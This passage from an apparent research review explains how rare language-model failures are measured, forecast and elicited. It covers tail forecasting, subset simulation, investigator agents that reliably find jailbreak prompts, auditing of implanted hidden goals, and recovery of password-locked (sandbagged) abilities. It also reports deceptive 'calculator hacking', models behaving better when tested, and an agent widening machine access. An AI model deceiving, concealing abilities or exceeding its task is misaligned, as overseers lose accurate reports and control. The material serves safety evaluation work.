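Most savings were above twofold, and the largest was 156-fold, for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on one template with 16 answers per vote. With four answers per vote on the same template, the saving almost vanished, because random slips, which don't cluster, then caused more of the failures. On one template, the method measured failure rates of 0.025% for gpt-oss-20b, 0.033% for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and 0.061% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. An ordinary benchmark of a few hundred questions couldn't detect these differences.

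"Five nines" means 99.999% reliability, or a failure rate below $10^{-5}$. For some models and templates, a million evaluations contained no failure, which puts the upper limit of a 99% confidence interval at $5.3 \times 10^{-6}$. To save computation, Kim and colleagues stored 16 to 40 answers for each version and drew from these repeatedly, so a million evaluations reuse about 100,000 problems. The bound is therefore weaker evidence about the model's future answers than one from a million fresh evaluations would be.

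### Forecasting from the largest elicitation probabilities

All of these methods need either a failure to learn from or access to the model's internals. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict failures among far more prompts than they test, using a test in which none may have occurred. They define three kinds of risk for a set of $n$ prompts. The worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among them. The behaviour frequency is the share of prompts whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold. The aggregate risk is the chance of seeing the behaviour at least once if the model answers each prompt once:

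$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n}(1 - p_i)$$

These can differ greatly between models with the same average. In the example from the start, model A insults the user with probability $10^{-4}$ on every prompt, while model B does so every time on one prompt in 10,000.

| For 10,000 random prompts | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 0.0001 | 1, if they include a trigger (63% chance) |
| Behaviour frequency, threshold 0.5 | 0 | 0.0001 |
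| Aggregate risk | 63% | 63% |

The forecast starts from the elicitation probability $p$ of each test prompt, which can be measured even when it is tiny. Jones and colleagues convert it into a score by taking logarithms twice:

$$\psi = -\log(-\log p)$$

They then assume that the highest scores follow the tail of a Gumbel distribution, one of three shapes that the largest values of a big random sample tend towards under fairly general conditions. If $\psi(n)$ is the score that a fraction $1/n$ of prompts exceed, a Gumbel tail gives a straight line:

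$$\log\frac{1}{n} = a\,\psi(n) + b \qquad\text{so}\qquad \psi(n) = -\frac{\log n + b}{a}$$

They fit $a$ and $b$ to the ten highest scores in the test, extend the line to a larger $n$, and convert the predicted score $\psi$ back to a probability with $p = e^{-e^{-\psi}}$.

As a made-up example with two points instead of ten, suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, the top 1% have elicitation probabilities above $10^{-6}$ and the top 0.1% above $10^{-5}$. The scores at these two points are −2.626 and −2.443, which gives $a \approx -12.6$ and $b \approx -37.8$. On this line, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies $-\log p$ by 5/6.

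| Prompts | $-\log_{10} p$ | Highest elicitation probability | |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | $1 \times 10^{-6}$ | measured |
| 1,000 | 5 | $1 \times 10^{-5}$ | measured |
| 10,000 | 4.17 | $6.8 \times 10^{-5}$ | forecast |
| 100,000 | 3.47 | $3.4 \times 10^{-4}$ | forecast |
| 1 billion | 1.67 | 0.021 | forecast |

A small error in the test causes a larger error in the forecast as the forecast extends to more prompts. If the top 1% had started at $2 \times 10^{-6}$ instead, the forecast for 100,000 prompts would fall to $1.4 \times 10^{-4}$, and the forecast for a billion would fall to 0.005, a quarter of its original value.

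For the main test, the researchers chose 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances and had a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 100,000 prompts asking about each. They computed, without sampling, the probability that a model would answer with one particular sentence containing harmful instructions. For two Claude models and their base models, they used 100 to 1,000 of the prompts to forecast the worst-query risk among 10,000 to 90,000 others.

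The Gumbel method's forecasts missed by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. A baseline that fitted a bell curve to all the scores missed by 2.4 orders, a factor of about 250. The baseline also underestimated the risk more often, in 72% of cases compared with 34% for the Gumbel method. The Gumbel method fits its line only to the highest-scoring prompts, which are the ones that matter for the maximum, whereas the bell curve mostly reflects the rest.

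Jones and colleagues report that 72% of their forecasts were within one order of magnitude of the true value. If this figure and the average error cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Part of the error is unavoidable, because the highest value among 90,000 random prompts depends partly on chance. For aggregate risk, forecasts from 1,000 prompts were off by 1.3 orders of magnitude, compared with 2.5 for the baseline.

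The probability of one fixed sentence leaves out every other way of giving the same instructions. A smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku instead sampled at least 100 answers to each prompt and counted those that contained a telling keyword. Forecasts of worst-query risk were off by an average of 0.17 orders of magnitude, a factor of 1.5. However, the probabilities were much higher in this test, and a forecast has less room for error when the true value is close to 1.

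The method assumes that test prompts and deployment prompts come from the same distribution. This is rarely exactly true, because attackers change their prompts when the first ones fail and ordinary users find new uses for a model. Even when the assumption holds, extrapolating along a straight line can fail. A test of 1,000 random prompts has a 9.5% chance of including one of model B's triggers. If it includes none, all the scores come from prompts on which B practically never insults anyone, and they contain no sign of the triggers. Extrapolation works for a risk that rises gradually from prompt to prompt, as it may for rewordings of the same request, but not for a rare trigger unlike the other prompts.

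### Splitting a small probability into larger ones

Eshra and colleagues avoid extrapolation by moving towards the rare event in stages. Their method, RareTrap, needs a score for how severe each answer is, such as its length. If $F_1, F_2, \ldots, F_m$ are increasingly severe events, each contained in the one before, the probability of the last one is

$$P(F_m) = P(F_1)\,P(F_2 \mid F_1)\cdots P(F_m \mid F_{m-1})$$

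Each factor can be around 0.1, which is easy to measure, even when the product is tiny. Engineers call this approach subset simulation and use it to estimate how often structures fail.

The method first sends the model 1,000 random prompts and keeps the 100 with the most severe answers. The lowest severity among these becomes the first threshold, so a tenth of the prompts reach it. The method then makes small random changes to the kept prompts and accepts a change only if the new answer still reaches the threshold. A further rule keeps the accepted prompts in the proportions they would have in the original distribution. After 900 new evaluations there are again 1,000 prompts, all of which reach the threshold, and the process repeats with the 100 that have the most severe answers.

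For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, the target event was an output of at least 20,000 tokens, and the run went through four levels:

| Level | Threshold in tokens | Share that reached it | Probability so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 878 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 1,719 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 8,118 | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| 4 | 20,000 | 0.335 | 0.000335 |

The estimate is $0.1^3 \times 0.335 = 3.35 \times 10^{-4}$, from $1{,}000 + 3 \times 900 = 3{,}700$ evaluations. Plain sampling with 3,700 prompts would produce about one such output. If the prompts at each level were independent, the estimate would have a relative error of about 17%. Plain sampling would need about 100,000 prompts to match that. The prompts aren't independent, because many descend from the same few ancestors, so the true error is larger. Eshra and colleagues give no error for this estimate. They checked four estimates for open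 models against plain sampling, and the average of five runs fell within the 95% confidence interval each time. They make no claim about accuracy for much rarer events.

To get a prompt distribution that supports small random changes, RareTrap draws 200 random numbers and converts them into 40 tokens, using the vectors that a small language model assigns to its vocabulary. The resulting prompts don't read like something a person would write. Anthropic's safety filter blocked 73% of the starting prompts for Sonnet 4.6. If blocked prompts never lead to long outputs, the probability of a long output among unblocked prompts is about $1.2 \times 10^{-3}$, nearly four times the published figure.

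Building prompts from another small model's vectors changes the prompt distribution and can greatly change the estimate. For Nemotron-Nano-9B, the probability of an over-long output was 0.545 with prompts built from its own vectors and 0.0093 with prompts built from those of Qwen3-0.6B. This 59-fold difference is the largest in the results, though Eshra and colleagues describe the differences as up to two orders of magnitude. The direction of the change can also depend on the behaviour. For a newer Nemotron model, moving from Qwen3 prompts to Qwen2.5 prompts made over-long outputs five times as common but highly repetitive outputs one-ninth as common.

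RareTrap can therefore compare models on the same artificial prompts. On the Qwen3 prompts, open models' probability of producing an over-long output ranged from 0.0013 for the newer Nemotron model to 1 for Phi-4-reasoning. Eshra and colleagues say these figures do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in deployment.

### Replaying real conversations

In OpenAI's deployment simulation, Williams and colleagues take recent ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, cut each one off after a user's message, and have an unreleased model write the next response. Another model grades the responses for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After release, they grade real conversations in the same way and compare the two sets of rates. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four versions of GPT-5.

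Forecast rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the real ones, which is less impressive than it sounds because many rates hardly change between releases. The preregistered main hypothesis was that the simulation would predict GPT-5.4's rates better than assuming they would match the previous model's. The results didn't support this. The simulation did better on 11 of the 20 categories, but not on average. It was more useful for the 11 categories whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, where it had the smaller error in eight.

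The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction. To find the cause, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 continue conversations from its own deployment, which removes any difference in prompts. Most of the error remained, so most of it came from differences between the simulated system and the real one. They calculate that with a perfect simulation, the largest error in any category would have been about 2.5-fold.

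Recent conversations from the same service are therefore a good stand-in for future ones, at least between similar models. Using older conversations from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, raised the average error from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. Even within one model's deployment, rates typically varied more from week to week than between successive models, although OpenAI also changed its system prompts during those weeks.

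Real conversations are also less likely than test prompts to be recognised as tests. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts, it labelled at least 98.9% of those from conventional evaluations as tests, compared with 5.4% of those from real use. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, test prompts would make rare misbehaviour look rarer than it is.

The simulation's weakness is its sample size. Williams and colleagues calculated how common a new, unforeseen kind of misbehaviour would have to be for their check of about 700,000 real conversations to reveal it. They assumed that their automated audit detects anything that occurs at least ten times, and allowed for up to ten new kinds. For a 95% chance of catching them all, each must have at most a 0.5% chance of occurring fewer than ten times. That requires an expected count of about 20 in the 700,000 conversations,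 or a rate of about $2.9 \times 10^{-5}$.

The audit found nothing new in GPT-5.4's conversations. The evidence that the audit would notice ten cases is weak, because it comes from one retrospective success with calculator hacking, which was fairly common. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of 1 million. They suggest oversampling risky conversations and reweighting the results, as in importance sampling.

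### What a developer can claim

A defensible claim includes the prompts, the grader and the likely error. Before releasing GPT-5.4, OpenAI could have predicted that its grader would flag harassment in about 0.04% of ChatGPT responses, give or take a factor of five. The prediction would have covered conversations like those of the previous months, excluding business accounts and conversations with attached files. The actual figure was 0.06%, so the prediction would have been correct. It would not have covered programmers who use the model through the API, because the sample excluded them.

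When a behaviour never appears in a sample, the limit we can put on its rate depends on whether anyone was looking for it. If a reliable grader checks 700,000 representative responses for one specified behaviour and finds none, the rule of three gives an upper bound of $4.3 \times 10^{-6}$ on its rate. At that rate, a service that gives a billion responses a day would still produce 4,300 cases a day. For a behaviour nobody had thought of, the threshold of $2.9 \times 10^{-5}$ would allow almost 29,000 cases a day.

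To claim less than that, a developer has to rely on assumptions that the sample can't confirm. A developer can use a forecast like that of Jones and colleagues as a warning that a behaviour will probably appear at a larger scale, even if the number is off by a factor of 50. The forecast is much weaker evidence that the behaviour won't appear, because a single unfamiliar kind of prompt can break the trend.

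The frequency of a behaviour can also change after release even if the model doesn't. If a user finds a prompt that triggers the behaviour every time and posts it online, other people will start sending it, and the prompts used to calculate the original figure will no longer represent what users send.

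## Finding a rare behaviour with prompts and automated search

A behaviour that a model shows once in a million responses on average can appear in half of its responses to the right prompt. A language model predicts how a text continues, so everything in the prompt is evidence about what comes next.

Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect. The odds of a behaviour are the probability that it occurs divided by the probability that it doesn't. Each independent piece of context multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, which is how much more common that context is in texts that go on to show the behaviour than in texts that don't:

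$$\text{odds with context} = \text{odds without it} \times L_1 \times L_2 \times \cdots$$

Suppose the odds of an insult are $10^{-6}$, and a prompt contains six independent pieces of context, such as a quarrel or a rude character, that each multiply those odds by ten. The odds become $10^{-6} \times 10^6 = 1$, or a probability of 50%. With four pieces the probability is only about 1%, and with eight it is 99%. Pieces that overlap raise the odds by less. If the last three of the six only repeat what the first three imply, the odds reach only $10^{-3}$.

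A tester would need about three million ordinary responses for a 95% chance of seeing this insult, but only five responses to the six-piece prompt. Such a prompt must be rare, because otherwise its insults alone would raise the average rate above one in a million.

### Whether some prompt always works

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, turned this reasoning into a theorem. They write the model as a mixture of an ill-behaved component $P_-$ and a well-behaved component $P_+$:

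$$P = \alpha P_- + (1-\alpha)P_+$$

Here $\alpha$ is the weight of the ill-behaved component before any prompt. After a prompt $s$, the odds that the next sentence comes from that component are

$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha} \cdot \frac{P_-(s)}{P_+(s)}$$

A prompt that is far more probable under $P_-$ than under $P_+$ can therefore outweigh a very small $\alpha$.

The theorem rests on two assumptions about the components. First, the ill-behaved one must stay ill-behaved after every prompt. If each sentence has a score from −1 (very bad) to 1 (very good), its average score must never rise above some negative number $\gamma$. Second, the components must remain distinguishable: however much text $P_-$ has already written, the KL divergence from its next sentence to that of $P_+$ must on average exceed some fixed number $d$. Each sentence from $P_-$ then multiplies the odds by roughly $e^d$ or more,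 and there is a prompt of

$$\frac{1}{d}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\alpha} + \ln\frac{1}{\epsilon} + \ln 4\right)$$

sentences that brings the whole model's average score below $\gamma + \epsilon$. With $\alpha = 10^{-6}$, $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $d = \ln 10$, so that each sentence counts tenfold as in the example above, eight sentences are enough. Training that makes the ill-behaved component a thousand times rarer adds only three more. So does a filter that picks the best of 1,000 responses, because choosing from $n$ responses adds $\ln(n)/d$ sentences.

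This result needs more than a nonzero probability, although the abstract applies it to any behaviour with a finite probability. Model A, for example, insults the user with probability $10^{-4}$ whatever the prompt, so no prompt can make insults more likely. The theorem doesn't apply to it because the ill-behaved component would have to keep writing mostly insults, however long the text. The probability that model A does this shrinks towards zero as the text gets longer, so no fixed $\alpha$ above zero fits.

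Real models respond to context, which makes them more like the mixture than like model A. However, safety training can teach a model to refuse the kind of prompt that would point to an ill-behaved component, and the first assumption then fails. Wolf and colleagues present the mixture as one analysable way to model a language model.

Their experiments support the mechanism more than the assumptions. They couldn't extract components from a real model, so they fine-tuned a copy of Llama 2 13B chat to be disagreeable and used it in place of $P_-$. About three sentences of text from this copy made the original model disagreeable, which is close to the length they estimated from the theory. But a copy trained to differ from the original will be distinguishable from it whether or not the original contains a disagreeable component.

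They also estimated that $d$ was about five times larger for the chat model than for the pretrained one, and conjectured that reinforcement learning from human feedback makes bad behaviour rarer but also easier to single out with a prompt. If $d$ rises fivefold, $\alpha$ can fall from $10^{-2}$ to $10^{-10}$ without increasing the number of sentences needed to reach even odds.

### Asking for several answers at once

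Some rare answers need no special context. Zhang and colleagues found that human raters favour typical text, which leads to a loss of variety. They proposed a simple way round this called verbalized sampling. For example, instead of asking for one joke, the user asks for several, with a probability for each. The user can also ask only for jokes with a low probability.

Suppose a model tells the same joke 90% of the time when asked for one. Ten separate requests will produce that joke about nine times, but a single request for a list of ten will usually produce it once. The model writes each item with the earlier ones in its context, and lists in its training data seldom repeat an item, so a varied list is the most typical reply to a request for ten jokes.

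The model generates the stated probabilities as text, so an answer it labels "5%" might have a probability of 40% or one in a million when someone makes the ordinary request. Verbalized sampling can therefore suggest behaviours to look for, but a tester still has to measure how often they occur, by sampling or from the token probabilities. It is also unlikely to help with topics the model has been trained to refuse, since the model can refuse to write the list too.

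### Training a model to write the prompts

If nobody knows which prompt will work, a second model can learn to find it. Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, trained such investigators to take a desired response $y$ and write a prompt $x$ that leads to it. If $Q$ is the investigator and $M$ the tested model, training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim Q}\bigl[\log M(y \mid x)\bigr] + \lambda_1 H(Q) + \lambda_2\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim Q}\bigl[\log M(x)\bigr]$$

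averaged over the desired responses. The first term rewards prompts that make the response likely, the second rewards variety, and the third rewards natural wording, since earlier automated attacks often found strings of gibberish. When both weights are 1, the objective equals

$$\log M(y) - KL\bigl(Q(x \mid y)\,\|\,M(x \mid y)\bigr)$$

The best investigator would then write each prompt with its posterior probability given the response. The divergence is a reverse KL, so the search for rare behaviour is also mode-seeking, and in practice it collapsed.

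Training has three stages:

1. The tested model answers a large number of ordinary prompts (a million in one experiment), and the investigator learns by supervised fine-tuning to predict the prompt from the answer.
2. The investigator writes several prompts for each desired response. DPO then trains it to prefer those that make the response more likely.
3. The second stage repeats, with a penalty on prompts that earlier versions of the investigator would have written. The final investigator combines the versions from all the rounds.

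The third stage is there because DPO often produced only one kind of prompt, which asked the model to repeat the desired text. The table shows how each stage affected the search for prompts that make a base model continue with a particular passage. Scores are log-probabilities, so closer to zero is better.

| Investigator | Average score | Best of several prompts | Entropy of prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
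| Supervised only | −1.229 | −0.844 | 0.897 |
| After DPO | −0.922 | −0.621 | 0.400 |
| All rounds combined | −1.150 | −0.528 | 1.432 |

DPO produced the best prompts on average, but with less than half the variety. The combined investigator's prompts were worse on average, but its best ones were better. The best prompts matter more in a search because one working prompt is enough.

The investigator's success rate on 50 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B was 42% after the supervised stage and at least 98% after DPO. It could try 25 prompts per request, and the automated grader produces some false positives. The same prompts worked on 26% of the requests with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 16% with GPT-4o. When Li and colleagues replaced the real user conversations in the supervised stage with synthetic ones, these rates fell to zero and 8%, while the rate for Llama stayed at 100%. Much of the success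 against Claude and GPT-4o may therefore have come from imitating attacks that people had already written.

An investigator can also work from a description instead of an exact text. It writes a response that fits the description, then looks for a prompt that leads to that response. This method produced 85% of a set of common misconceptions and 81% of a set of symptoms from a psychiatric manual, again with 25 candidates each. The supervised stage alone reached 82% and 76%, so the later stages added little on these tasks.

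### Conversations and computer tasks

Some behaviours appear only after several exchanges, for example when a model gives a correct answer and then apologises for it because the user objects. In *Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train an investigator model to conduct the whole conversation. With a few thousand queries to the tested model, the investigator achieved average success rates of 45% for false admissions of error, 19% for failures to use information from earlier turns, and 77% for harmful requests. Fixed test conversations, written before the tested models came out, produced few or no failures.

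The investigator collapsed here too. When rewarded only for success, it tended to send the same message every turn, and the tested model repeated itself in reply. Huang and colleagues added a penalty for overlap between consecutive turns and had the investigator choose a strategy before writing each message.

Wolf and colleagues' framework predicts that eliciting a rare behaviour takes more effort in a conversation than with a single long prompt, because the model's own polite replies become part of the context and count as evidence for the well-behaved component. But a conversation also lets the user react to what the model has just written, which can help. The success rates above don't separate the two effects.

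A model that operates a computer can do harm even when nobody is trying to provoke it. In *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms*, Jones, Zhang and colleagues (2026) started from ordinary tasks in a public benchmark for computer-use agents. Their system, AutoElicit, uses a language model to propose a harm that could plausibly occur during a task and a small change to the instruction that might make that harm more likely. It uses verbalized sampling to keep the proposals varied. The system then runs the agent, examines what it did and revises the instruction, while checking that the wording stays realistic and harmless. In one case, an agent asked to set up a restricted account enabled password logins for the entire machine.

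AutoElicit found harmful actions by Claude 4.5 Haiku from 72.5% of its starting points in operating-system tasks and 60.8% in tasks that used several applications. These percentages measure how often the search succeeded, not how often the agent does harm. A search that revises an instruction until the agent does harm can succeed on most tasks even if the original instructions almost never lead to harm.

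### When nearly every attempt fails

All these searches learn from partial success, which is scarce when a behaviour is very rare. In the example with insults, a prompt with two of the six pieces of context is a hundred times more likely to produce an insult than a prompt with none, but the probability is still only $10^{-4}$. Eight responses to each prompt will almost certainly contain no insult, so the investigator gets the same reward for both and can't learn which prompt is better.

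Transluce, a non-profit research lab, developed a reward that does distinguish them. Schwettmann (2025), in *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, a talk about the lab's work, describes it as a lower bound, the propensity bound or PRBO, calculated from the responses of a separate proposal model. In the simplest case, where a response either shows the behaviour or doesn't, a bound of this kind follows from the formula for importance sampling. If $p$ is the elicitation probability, $P(y)$ the tested model's probability for response $y$, and $Q_h$ the proposal's distribution restricted to responses that show the behaviour, then

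$$\log p \;\geq\; \sum_y Q_h(y)\log\frac{P(y)}{Q_h(y)}$$

The gap between the two sides is $KL(Q_h\|P_h)$, where $P_h$ is the tested model's distribution restricted in the same way. Every sampled response now provides information, because the tested model gives some probability even to responses it would never produce in practice. If the bound is equally tight for both prompts in the example, the better prompt scores 4.6 nats higher.

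The bound is also less sensitive than importance sampling to gaps in the proposal. For the poor proposal in the earlier example, which almost never produced harmful answer B, the bound is $8.0 \times 10^{-5}$, 20% below the true probability of $10^{-4}$. Most of the importance-sampling estimates were also about that low, but taking logarithms removes the occasional large overestimates. A tester who wants an accurate frequency still needs importance sampling. Both calculations require the tested model's token probabilities.

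Investigators trained with this reward found previously unknown behaviours in several open-weight models, including encouraging self-harm in response to ordinary-seeming prompts, according to the lab's summary on 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent* page. Results elsewhere are mixed. *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models* (Burzyński, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve hard cases, and neither plain reinforcement learning nor the propensity bound had appreciable success in more than one, although the bound did best when a single investigator trained on several behaviours together.

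The problem is worse for longer outputs and tasks, because the probabilities of successive tokens or actions multiply. Accepting any wording that fits a description avoids most of this difficulty for text, but not for long tasks. If a behaviour requires an agent to choose the harmful option at each of 20 steps, and the agent does so with a probability of one half each time, the behaviour occurs in about one in a million runs.

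An automated search also tends to find the judge's mistakes. *WeirdChat* (Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues, 2026), a public catalogue by Transluce, describes more than 1,300 patterns of unexpected behaviour that automated searches found in six open-weight models. For example, one model answered an English question about ethics in Russian. An early version of the judge for self-harm counted advice to put ice on the skin as harmful, and the searches often exploited errors like this one. People therefore reviewed the results, and the researchers revised the judge's instructions until its labels consistently matched the human labels. They then resampled responses to the prompts the searches had found. Some behaviours appeared in 1% of responses and others in nearly all of them, but these rates apply only to the selected prompts, not to ordinary use.

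### Not knowing what to look for

An investigator needs a description of a behaviour to search for it, and the most worrying behaviours may be ones that nobody has thought to describe. Asking the model is not a reliable way to discover such behaviours. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with implanted behaviours, such as excessive deference to the user, that the models don't reveal when asked directly.

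*Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports a test in which an automated investigator had to discover a model's hidden goal. A single investigator succeeded 13% of the time, and often failed because it fixed on an early guess. Running many investigators in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%. Four independent investigators would do about as well if someone could always recognise a right answer among theirs. The parallel investigators therefore probably shared many of the same wrong guesses, or the pooling step failed to pick out the right ones.

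Another approach compares the model before and after fine-tuning. Goodfire's *Model diff amplification*, a report of preliminary results by an interpretability company, proposes exaggerating whatever the training changed in the logits. If we add the change $a$ more times, each token's probability becomes proportional to

$$P_{\text{after}}\left(\frac{P_{\text{after}}}{P_{\text{before}}}\right)^{a}$$

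Suppose training raised the probability of an odd response's first token from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-4}$. With $a = 1$, this probability rises to about $10^{-2}$, and the response appears in a short test even if nobody has described it beforehand. The method suits behaviours that training introduced by accident, but a behaviour that training suppressed from $10^{-2}$ to $10^{-4}$ would fall further, to about $10^{-6}$.

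An optimised string may trigger a behaviour reliably but be something no user would type, so the searcher must also decide which prompts to consider. *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character* (Rahn, Qi and colleagues, 2026) therefore searches for categories of user queries that make a model violate its intended character. A category can be broad enough to include queries that occur in real use and still narrow enough to produce the failure reliably.

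### What a failed search is worth

A search that finds nothing doesn't give the kind of bound that random sampling does. If 100,000 random prompts from ordinary use produce no failure, the rule of three limits the average frequency of failure in ordinary use to $3 \times 10^{-5}$. If an investigator writes 100,000 prompts and none produces a failure, the same limit applies at best to prompts that this investigator would write, and all 100,000 may be variations of the same unsuccessful idea.

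Developers can use models with implanted behaviours to judge how much a failed search means, because testers know what the search should have found. Suppose a search method finds implanted behaviours 42% of the time and never raises a false alarm. If a developer thought it 50% likely that a model had a hidden behaviour, a failed search should lower that estimate to 37%. If the method succeeded only 13% of the time, the estimate should fall only to 47%. Even these reductions assume that naturally occurring behaviours are as easy to find as implanted ones.

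### When the prompt dictates the output

The opposite mistake is to infer too much from a successful search. If a model repeats an insulting sentence on request, that shows that it follows instructions, but not that it tends to insult people. *Thinking about propensity evaluations* draws this distinction between what a system can do and what it tends to do.

Bayes' rule also shows that the prompt with the highest success rate doesn't always give the best evidence. Suppose one model is inclined to insult users and another isn't, but both repeat an insulting sentence 95% of the time when told to. The likelihood ratio is 1, so the repetition doesn't help us tell which model we have. If the first model answers an ordinary question with an insult 1% of the time and the second does so once in a million times, a single insult favours the first by 10,000 to 1.

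By this standard, the investigators' results vary in value. They got Llama-3.1-8B to produce 98.8% of a set of harmful sentences word for word, but a prompt can do this by including the sentence for the model to repeat. They also got the model to affirm common misconceptions, such as that a vampire's bite turns people into vampires. In that prompt, the user described being bitten and starting to change. The model went along with the story, so its answer is only weak evidence that it holds the misconception.

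Anthropic's tool Bloom writes test scenarios automatically and reports an elicitation rate, which is the share of runs that a judge scores at least 7 out of 10 for the behaviour. Its first four benchmarks include one for self-preservation and one for sabotage that the model is told to carry out. A high rate on the sabotage benchmark shows that a model will obey such instructions, but is not evidence that it would sabotage anything unasked.

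Researchers can test for an inclination by changing one feature of a situation at a time and checking whether the behaviour changes. Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026), in *Propensity Inference*, did this with 12 features across 11 environments and 23 models. Six of the features were strategic, meaning that they should matter to a model pursuing a goal, and six were not. The two groups explained about equal amounts of the models' unsanctioned behaviour, so an unsanctioned action alone is not good evidence of a strategic motive. The researchers also guarded against circular analysis, which means picking a scenario because it shows an effect and then measuring the effect with the same data.

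When the concern is misuse, a model can cause harm just by following a prompt, because the user can act on dangerous instructions whatever the model's usual tendencies. The harm then depends on how much of the dangerous content came from the model, since a response that only repeats the prompt gives the user nothing new.

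## Recovering suppressed behaviours by further training

A model can keep a behaviour in two senses. The behaviour may still be likely enough to appear with enough samples or the right prompt, or its probability may be negligible while the weights still hold most of what is needed to produce it. Fine-tuning can move a behaviour from the first state to the second, and a little more training then brings it back.

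Full support is not evidence that a model has retained an ability, because softmax gives every string a positive probability. A model with no ability in Korean that picks each token uniformly at random from a vocabulary of 50,000 would still write a given 100-token Korean translation with a probability of about $10^{-470}$. A model that is fluent in Korean but trained never to use it may also give that translation a probability too small for it to be sampled in practice. The two models differ in how much further training each needs before it can translate.

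### Comparing a suppressed model with one that never learned

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) built almost exactly this pair in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. They trained a small model on equal amounts of English and Korean, and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's output probabilities on text in both languages, until the KL divergence between them was close to zero. A third model, starting from random weights, learned to copy the same outputs.

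All three models now behaved almost identically. When Lee and colleagues fine-tuned each on Korean for 500 steps, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster than the other two, which learned at about the same pace. The result was similar when the suppressed ability was multiplication and division. Since the outputs had matched, the difference must have come from what was left in the weights. *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for removing knowledge from models, points out that the usual methods treat a model's answers to test questions as sufficient evidence of the knowledge it retains. Lee and colleagues' experiment is a direct counterexample to that assumption.

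The same comparison works for other behaviours. A tester takes the suppressed model and a control that never had the ability, fine-tunes both on the same examples, and compares how quickly they improve. If the suppressed model reaches 80% accuracy after 50 steps and the control needs 2,000, the suppressed model's weights had kept something that made recovery 40 times faster. If both need 2,000 steps, the fine-tuning probably built the ability from scratch.

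The control must be as capable as the suppressed model in other respects. A network with random weights would learn everything more slowly, so any pretrained model would look as though it had a hidden ability by comparison. The learning rate also matters, because a model can seem to resist retraining at one rate and recover quickly at another. Lee and colleagues therefore tried several learning rates and judged each model by its fastest recovery.

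### Fine-tuning as a thin layer

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, made an early and influential case that fine-tuning leaves old abilities in place. In one experiment, they pretrained a small model to count how often the letter "a" occurs in a string, then fine-tuned it to count "b". In the fine-tuning data, "b" could always occur exactly once more than "a", so the model could count "a" as before and add one. It seems to have done so, because after fine-tuning with a low learning rate, removing only 5 to 15 neurons restored its ability to count "a". Jain and colleagues call such a small change on top of an existing ability a "wrapper".

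They also trained the models to count "a" again. Models that had often practised counting "b" in pretraining recovered within 100 to 1,000 steps. Those that had rarely practised it took about 3,000 steps, only about a third fewer than the roughly 4,500 needed by a control that had never learned to count "a".

In a second experiment, Jain and colleagues took models that write short children's stories, fine-tuned them to stop writing plot twists, then trained them to write twists again. They compared these models with a control whose pretraining data had contained no stories with twists. Two of the six fine-tuned models give the fairest comparison, because after the suppression stage they produced twists as rarely as the control did.

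| Share of stories with a twist | Before retraining | 30 steps | 300 steps | 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suppressed, higher learning rate | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| Suppressed, lower learning rate | 12% | 44% | 81% | 81% |
| Never trained on twists | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

The suppressed models recovered sooner, but the control caught up, so a tester who looked only at the last column would wrongly conclude that all three had a suppressed ability. The percentages are also imprecise. Nearly all of those published are multiples of one-sixteenth, which suggests that each came from 16 stories. If so, 56% against 31% is only nine stories against five. The training loss is better evidence, because it fell quickly in the suppressed models to a level that the controls never reached.

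*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, still describes safety training as a wrapper that suppresses abilities without removing them. How thin the wrapper is depends on how long and how hard the model is trained. Jain and colleagues found larger internal changes at higher learning rates. In Luo and colleagues' grammar experiments, the traces of deleted expansions eventually faded, long after the model had stopped using them.

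### Models trained to hide an ability

For naturally occurring behaviours, it is often unclear whether fine-tuning has revealed an ability or taught it. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* by deliberately hiding abilities. They trained models to solve problems well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. Using the password, they could confirm that the ability was still there, and they tested whether someone without the password could recover it.

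For tasks with long answers, such as coding or mathematics problems, fine-tuning on a single good solution often restored most of the performance. No model learns to program from one example, so this is strong evidence that the ability was still there. Recovery on multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer carries much less information than a full solution. Training on one area of mathematics also restored performance in the others.

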